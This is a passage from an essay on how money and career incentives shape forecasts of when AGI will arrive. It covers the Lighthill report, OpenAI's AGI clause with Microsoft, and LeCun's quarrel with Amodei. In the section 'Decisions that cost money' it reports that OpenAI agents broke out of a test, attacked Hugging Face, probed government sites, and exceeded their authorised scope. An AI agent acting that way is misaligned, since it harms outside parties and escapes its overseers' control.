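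We don't know how much the steer affected Lighthill's verdict. He had argued throughout his career that research should stay close to practical problems, so he might have reached the same verdict without any encouragement. But a funder looking for reasons to spend less doesn't need to influence a reviewer if it can choose one who is already sceptical. Selection can favour the most sceptical reviewers in the same way that it can favour the most optimistic applicants.

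Local rivalries affected the reaction too. Donald Michie defended his Edinburgh department's work and asked for more computing equipment, while his colleague Christopher Longuet-Higgins sided with Lighthill. The department had already split over administrative duties and access to computers, and the university had considered moving Longuet-Higgins's group out. Each man recommended his own kind of research. Longuet-Higgins valued AI mainly as a way to understand the mind, and in his response he coined the name "cognitive science" for such work.

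McCarthy had less money at stake, because his laboratory was in California and funded by the American defence department. He still had his field's reputation to defend, but he conceded that much AI research suffered from what he called the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do something new and publishes the result without explaining how the program works. He also judged the field "only moderately successful" so far. These concessions make the rest of his reply more credible, since someone who only wanted to protect AI's funding wouldn't have made them.

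According to Bushell, money for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly after the report. But in a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, Lighthill claimed that the report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, with Michie moved "to the sidelines". If he was right, the report did more to settle who should do AI research than whether machines could think.

### What an early date is worth to an AI company

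Today's AI companies compete for investors, staff and political influence, and a short timeline can help with all of them.

An investor who discounts future money at 15 percent a year would value a hypothetical $10 trillion payoff to the company that builds AGI at about $6.6 trillion today if it were three years away, but at only $1.2 trillion if it were 15 years away. The earlier date makes the payoff look more than five times as valuable, even if the company's products and chance of success are the same. But leading companies now also sell widely used products, so their investors no longer have to rely on the forecast alone.

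A short timeline also helps with hiring, since people who expect AGI soon may feel that no other job matters as much. A government that expects AGI soon also has more reason to speed up construction of power stations for data centres, restrict chip exports to rival countries or pass rules that small competitors can't afford to follow.

Leaders who predict an early date also take risks. They can be embarrassed if the date passes without strong AI, and they frighten some of the customers and voters they need. They also face legal limits on what they claim. Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026, and Tahiti Infos' *Le patron d'Anthropic se défend de vouloir "céder le libre arbitre humain" à l'IA* (2026) reports the prospectus's claims that each version of Claude directly accelerates the development of the next and that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the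 contributions to the company's code in September. American investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so these claims deserve more trust than remarks in an interview, although they don't show who chose what to build.

### The AGI clause

For several years OpenAI had an unusually direct incentive to say that AGI had arrived. Under its partnership with Microsoft, an investor since 2019, declaring AGI could end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology. The contract's definition of AGI, like the one in OpenAI's charter, was very open to interpretation. The news site The Information reported in 2024 that the companies had also agreed on a financial test of whether OpenAI's systems could generate $100 billion in profits.

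Microsoft (2025) announced a revised agreement with OpenAI in October 2025. If OpenAI declared AGI, a panel of independent experts would have to verify it. Microsoft would then lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030, but it would keep its rights to models and products until 2032. OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue only until the panel verified AGI. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reports that this share was 20 percent. These terms gave OpenAI good reason to want an early verdict and Microsoft good reason to want a late one.

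The companies abolished the clause on 27 April 2026. OpenAI (2026) says its revenue payments will continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", subject to a total cap. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models until 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, the immediate reason for renegotiating was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon, which Microsoft feared would breach their contract.

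This deal is consistent with almost any timeline for AGI that the two companies might privately have expected. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times that it had given up exclusivity "in return for certainty", without fear that OpenAI would trigger the clause. Microsoft may have feared real AGI, or only that OpenAI would declare it prematurely. OpenAI gave up a chance to stop paying early, which would have been valuable if it expected the panel to verify AGI by 2028. But it gained the freedom to sell through other companies, and the cap limits what it will pay.

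### What doubt is worth to a sceptic

LeCun stands to gain a lot if his rivals' method fails. Investors valued his company, AMI Labs, at $3.5 billion when it raised money in March 2026, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). Investors who thought LLMs would produce AGI in three years would have little reason to pay for a slower alternative. Constantin (2026) noted in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* that LeCun was raising $1 billion for his own approach while warning that AI companies faced a "big bubble explosion" unless they raised their prices.

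But LeCun had these doubts before he started the company. He was criticising LLMs in 2022, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, which was building its own. He left in late 2025, after Meta had shifted its focus to catching up with its competitors and his project had become harder to pursue there. His doubts seem to have led him to start the company, though it now gives him a reason not to change his mind.

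Other sceptics also have something to gain. Chollet co-founded a company, Ndea, in 2025 to build the kind of program-searching AI he recommends. Marcus writes books and a newsletter for readers who expect him to criticise LLMs. Many academics have their standing at stake rather than money. Universities can't afford to train the largest models, and if scaling is enough, a lifetime's expertise in language or reasoning may count for little, as Sutton's bitter lesson implies. Yet excitement about AI also brings academics grants, students and invitations, so their incentives don't all favour doubt.

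The sums on the believers' side are much larger. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in April 2026, more than 240 times as much as AMI Labs. But people are more likely to respond to their own share than to a company's total value, and the founder of a $3.5 billion company may have more at stake than most OpenAI employees. Investors don't have to take sides. Nvidia has invested in AMI Labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, and it will sell chips to whichever of them succeeds.

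### LeCun's charge against Amodei

LeCun often attributes Amodei's views to self-interest. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a cyberattack that it said AI had carried out with almost no human oversight. LeCun responded that companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to scare politicians into regulating open-source competitors out of the market, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. The following April, according to Financial Express' *AI Guru Yann LeCun calls Anthropic’s Dario Amodei ‘deluded’*, he said that people like Amodei, who present AI as different in kind from earlier technologies, were "just deluded or biased by their vested interests".

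He went further in a post on X on 22 November 2026, a few days after Anthropic's shares began trading. He wrote that Amodei had been hyping the dangers of AI since GPT-2 in order to stay in control and outlaw open models, which anyone can download and run. He added that Amodei had left OpenAI because he wasn't going to have control there. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* also gives Amodei's own account, which is that he and his colleagues left because of strong convictions about scaling and its implications.

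Amodei doesn't appear to have answered the post. His long defence on X on 25 November responded to other critics, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had accused him of wanting people to hand over too much control to AI. He had already answered the main charge in July. The Free Press Journal's *'Anthropic Has Never Advocated For A Ban On Open-Weights Models'* reports that he denied ever seeking a ban on open-weights models and said one would mainly protect American AI companies from competition.

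Amodei's denial conflicts with LeCun's claim that he wants open models made illegal, but a weaker version of the charge is harder to dismiss. Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and these could cost a small developer relatively more than they cost Anthropic. The Indian Express's *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* reports that Anthropic was the only major frontier AI company that didn't sign a letter urging the US government not to restrict open models prematurely. The letter came from Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, sells chips to people who run open models. Amodei and Huang both favour policies that suit their businesses, though either policy might still be right.

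Commercial rivals make similar accusations. Mint's *AI pioneer Yann LeCun rejects Anthropic’s 50 percent job loss prediction* quotes a leaked memo in which Denise Dresser, who competes with Anthropic for customers as OpenAI's chief revenue officer, described Anthropic's message as "built on fear".

LeCun's explanations don't fit together easily. In an interview for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he called Amodei "completely deluded". That implies Amodei believes his own warnings, which someone who hypes dangers to get his way may not. LeCun also called the warnings from Amodei and Altman the worst marketing campaign imaginable. If so, they can't be explained as a way to win customers, though they might still be a way to win favourable regulation.

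The quarrel is mostly about danger, and it affects forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive only indirectly. Someone who wanted to frighten politicians would have a reason to say that it was close. In an essay published in early 2026, Amodei wrote that he expected AI capable of doing most or all jobs to arrive in "much less than 5 years".

### Decisions that cost money

OpenAI has several times given up sales because of warnings about powerful AI, which companies wouldn't do if the warnings were only a sales pitch. In July 2026 its agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The next month OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It announced a much broader pause in September, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training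 of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Reuters then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

These decisions gave competitors time to catch up, and suggest that OpenAI's managers really think their systems are powerful and hard to control. But the company had other reasons to be careful. Its agents had attacked another business, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had publicly held OpenAI's management responsible. An agent that exceeds its permissions is also hard to sell. The shelved model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is already in use, so OpenAI lost time rather than a whole product. A company can also worry about its current model without expecting strong AI soon. LeCun attributes the Hugging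 Face attack to a badly designed test environment at OpenAI.

Individuals have also been willing to give up money. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares that he said made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. NDTV reported at the time that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 before his shares had vested. Anthropic went public two months later, so he may have given up a lot of money. According to Forlini, Coxon claimed that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

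These sacrifices are good evidence that the people who made them are sincere, and strong evidence against the idea that everyone at AI companies is exaggerating for money, but they don't show that the warnings are correct. People who leave in protest are also the most worried, so their views don't show what their typical colleague believes. Incentives could still explain part of the disagreement, because a company that attracts believers will be full of people who sincerely believe.

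Incentives also don't explain some of the differences in opinion. The superforecasters surveyed in 2026 expected AGI slightly sooner than the experts did, though few of them stand to profit from it. People who do the same kind of work at the same company or university still disagree by decades about when it will arrive.

### Forecasts before and after the money

Researchers could test whether incentives change forecasts by following people whose incentives change. Every six months, they could ask several hundred employees of AI companies for confidential forecasts, using the same definition of AGI each time. Some of the employees would leave during the study, which would change their incentives.

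Suppose the people who leave had a median date of 2031 beforehand and 2035 a year later, while those who stay move from 2031 to 2032. Both groups see the same public progress, so the extra three-year shift would be related to leaving. Money could explain it, but so could doubts about the company's forecast that led people to leave, or the loss of access to unreleased models. The most useful cases would be people who left for unrelated reasons, such as a partner's new job in another city. The study should also ask everyone to predict the next year's test results, because if those who leave become worse at this, lost information may explain their new dates.

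Anthropic's share sale could be used to test whether money influences employees' forecasts without anyone having to leave the company. Companies usually stop employees from selling their shares for about six months after a listing. If Anthropic did the same, many of its staff will be able to sell from around May 2027 while keeping the same jobs and inside information. If those who sell most of their shares then predict later dates for strong AI, money was probably influencing them. But people who already have doubts may sell first. Comparing each person's forecasts from before and after they sell would partly deal with this.

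Private documents can also help, because people who were only making a sales pitch would probably talk differently in private. Emails from 2017, released in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, show its founders worrying about who would control an AGI five years before ChatGPT. They were negotiating over control of the company at the time, so self-interest may have shaped what they wrote, but they evidently took the prospect of AGI seriously.

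Sceptics should face the same tests, for instance when an academic who doubts LLMs starts a company to replace them. The evidence so far is only anecdotal. After leaving OpenAI in 2024, Kokotajlo still expected AGI soon. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who left the same year, said in 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. Neither seems to have forecast a date for AGI both shortly before and shortly after leaving, using the same definition each time.
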